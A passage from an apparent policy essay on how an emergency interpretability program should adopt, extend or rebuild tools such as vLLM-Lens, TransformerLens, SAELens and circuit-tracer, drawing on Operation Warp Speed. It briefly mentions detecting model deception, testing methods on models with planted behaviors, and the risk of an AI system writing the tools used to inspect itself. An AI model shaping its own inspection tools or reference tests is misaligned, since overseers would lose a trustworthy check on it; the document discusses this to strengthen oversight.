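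All three teams replaced the layer between the researcher and the inference engine but kept the engine. Writing a new engine would have meant repeating years of work on speed and hardware support. Their choices suggest that an emergency program should expect to write new code for accessing activations in large models but has little reason to replace vLLM or SGLang.

The teams also duplicated some work. For example, the Institute and Goodfire each had to work out which rows of a merged batch belonged to which request. A program could save time by funding one software layer that does this and requiring everyone to use it.

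Three cases can't show how often rebuilding is worthwhile, because teams that were happy with nnsight had no reason to announce a new tool, and none of the three includes the staff time its tool took. None lists security as a reason for rebuilding, though for closed models, protecting the weights may be a stronger reason than the ones listed.

### The case for putting the methods first

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think tools deserve little of the program's attention. Warp Speed required strong animal data or early human data before it backed a vaccine. Simpler methods have mostly outperformed dictionaries in practical comparisons, so a program with the same standard might not fund a large suite of dictionaries.

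Years of investment don't guarantee a useful platform. Monrad and colleagues noted in February 2021 that DNA vaccines had been licensed only for animals, despite decades of research. Researchers could similarly spend a year building excellent software for a method that never detects deception reliably.

No major group appears to argue that interpretability tools in general should wait. The closest is the Google DeepMind team that gave basic SAE research a lower priority in 2025, but that decision concerned one method. The skeptic's argument is also weaker against software for accessing a model's internals, because researchers need that software to compare interpretability methods.

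Warp Speed backed several technologies because any of them might fail, run late or be badly managed. Slaoui's plan was to support four platforms with two vaccines each. GAO counted six vaccines on three platforms in January 2021. An alignment program could likewise fund probes, activation oracles, dictionaries and natural language autoencoders together, test them on models with planted behaviors, and pay for large-scale training only after seeing the results. This works only if all the methods can use the same activations, which is another reason to settle the access layer early.

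### How coding agents change the choice

Adopting old software saves programmers less time than it used to. Lin reports that his team built interp-engine with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance", and he expects most people to use it through their own AI agents. Larson hopes to eventually automate writing TransformerLens adapters.

Suppose a tool takes 10 days to write and 20 days to check (the numbers are invented). If agents cut only the writing, to one day, the total falls from 30 days to 21. Adopting a tool that others have already checked still saves most of that time, but almost all of the saving now comes from skipping the checking. Shared tests, reference values, naming standards and data are therefore more valuable relative to shared code than they used to be.

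Checking may take longer, though, because agents can write a lot of plausible code quickly, and mistakes in interpretability software often produce wrong numbers without an error message. If the agent-written tool needed 35 days of checking, it would take 36 days in total, longer than when people wrote it by hand.

vLLM-Lens's developers found that coding agents could add new hooks fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internal code. Lin's announcement doesn't say how many errors his team's comparison of engines found in interp-engine itself, so we can't tell from it whether the AI-assisted code had more mistakes than usual.

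Agents are much more useful when their code can be tested against an independent reference. A wrong TransformerLens adapter should fail the comparison with Hugging Face's model whether a person or Claude wrote it. If an agent writes both the code and the expected answers, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. An alignment program might also be using an AI system to write the tools for inspecting that system or a closely related one, so it would want people, or at least unrelated models, to control the reference tests.

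### A verdict on each component

In the table, "adopt" means using a component with minor changes, "extend" means keeping its core and adding substantial new parts, and "rebuild" means writing a replacement, perhaps from a published design.

| Component | Verdict | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM or SGLang | Adopt | Already runs the largest open-weight models quickly | Upgrades slightly change activations |
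| vLLM-Lens or interp-engine | Extend | Makes activations available at close to normal speed | Changes inside the engine break it |
| TransformerLens and nnsight | Adopt for smaller models | Flexible, and many researchers know them | Wrong activations without an error message |
| Server for shared experiments | Rebuild for closed models | Existing designs don't protect secret weights well enough | Restrictions block useful experiments |
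| SAELens | Adopt | Trains on activations from any source | Few people can review its core code |
| Released dictionaries | Adopt for practice, retrain for new models | Each fits one place in one model | Missing or mislabeled features |
| circuit-tracer | Rebuild for the largest models | Needs backward passes and transcoders at every layer | Graphs too large to interpret |
| Neuronpedia | Extend in a private copy | Hosts many methods, and its parts run separately | Depends on Lin's knowledge of the code |
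| Hook names and file formats | Extend | Several schemes are in use, with few reference values | Teams keep using their own |
| Validation tests | Extend | Current tests focus on small models and final outputs | Errors at single hook points go unnoticed |

A program should probably start with the last two rows, although they are the least interesting to build. With one set of names and a file of correct activations for each model, engineers could replace any other component and check within minutes whether the numbers had changed. Otherwise, even a good replacement would raise doubts about every earlier result. A large program could also require its teams to use the standard, whereas the volunteers and small organizations behind the current tools can't require anyone to use one.

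The assessment of circuit-tracer is the least certain. Rebuilding it for a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model would take new research as well as engineering, and nobody knows whether the resulting attribution graphs would be readable. A program could reasonably postpone the rebuild until it had tried the graphs on a medium-sized model.

### How much time adoption would save

Suppose a program has twelve months and would need three of them to build its tools from scratch. Adopting existing tools saves two months of building but adds one month of integration, in which engineers connect the tools to the program's models and security systems. The tools are ready after two months instead of three, which leaves ten months for research instead of nine, or about 11% more.

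This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Let $a$ be the share of the original building time that remains when agents write the code, $c$ the months of integration, and $v$ the extra months of checking that new code needs. Then

$$\text{months gained by adopting} = (3a + v) - (a + c) = 2a + v - c$$

| Assumption | From scratch | With adoption | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 2 | 1 |
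| Integration takes three months | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Agents cut building time by 80% | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| The same, but new code needs an extra month of checking | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Integration could easily take three months at a company whose models run in JAX or on a private engine. Agents reduce the advantage of adoption because they speed up building from scratch more than they speed up connecting and checking someone else's tool. With one month of integration and no extra checking, the advantage disappears once agents halve the building time. It returns in the last row, which adds checking time for new code. The choice therefore depends mostly on how much checking new code needs, which nobody seems to have measured.

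Hidden errors could also reverse the result. If adopted code were 25 percentage points more likely than new code to contain an error that wasted four months, adopting it would add an expected loss of one month, which cancels the gain in the original example. For models that many people have already studied, adopted code seems less likely than new code to contain such an error, because other users have had time to find mistakes. Past use provides less reassurance when the code is applied to a new closed model.

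The example also assumes that research stops until the tools are ready. Warp Speed avoided a similar delay by having companies start large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, at the risk of wasting the doses. An alignment program could have researchers study small models with TransformerLens and nnsight from the first day while engineers built the tools for large ones. If half the research could proceed this way, a month's delay in the new tools would lose the program about half a month of research. The program would sometimes have to repeat work when the new tools arrived, but it could choose components on their merits instead of taking whatever was ready first.

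### What funding before an emergency would buy

Before the pandemic, Slaoui proposed a permanent organization to develop vaccines against likely threats and make small quantities of them, but nobody funded it. In December 2020 he told the Milken Institute that the United States was losing $20 billion a day and should spend $300 million a year on preparation between pandemics, which equals about 22 minutes of losses at that rate.

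Early funding could also have produced mRNA vaccines sooner. IFP argues that much of the groundwork was available years before anyone used it against Covid-19.

Useful preparation for interpretability would cost much less than a vaccine factory. Ten engineers at an assumed $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year, a third of NDIF's four-year grant. They could maintain the main libraries, test them on models too large for one machine, and publish reference activations for each major open-weight model, none of which depends on feature dictionaries turning out to be useful.

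The program could also spend the money on practice, an idea suggested by the MERS research. In what Corbett and colleagues call a prototype approach, researchers study one member of a virus family in depth so that they can respond quickly to another. A large open-weight model could serve as the prototype for closed models. Engineers could practice on it everything they would have to do inside a company, from attaching hooks to training dictionaries on a secure server. The practice would transfer less well to a closed model with an unusual design, so engineers would want to try several architectures.

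Warp Speed also rehearsed distribution, first with tabletop exercises and later with mock deliveries, and found something to improve each time. An interpretability team could rehearse similarly whenever a major open-weight model comes out, and time how long it takes to get correct activations, run a set of probes and train a first dictionary. After a few rounds, the team could replace the invented month figures in the schedule above with measured times.

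Some things would be hard to arrange in advance without the companies' help, especially access to closed models and agreements about who owns the results. Negotiating them could take longer than writing the software, and coding agents won't speed up the negotiations much. A funder could start with a small agreement that lets a few outside engineers test the tools on an older closed model, where a leak would do less damage.
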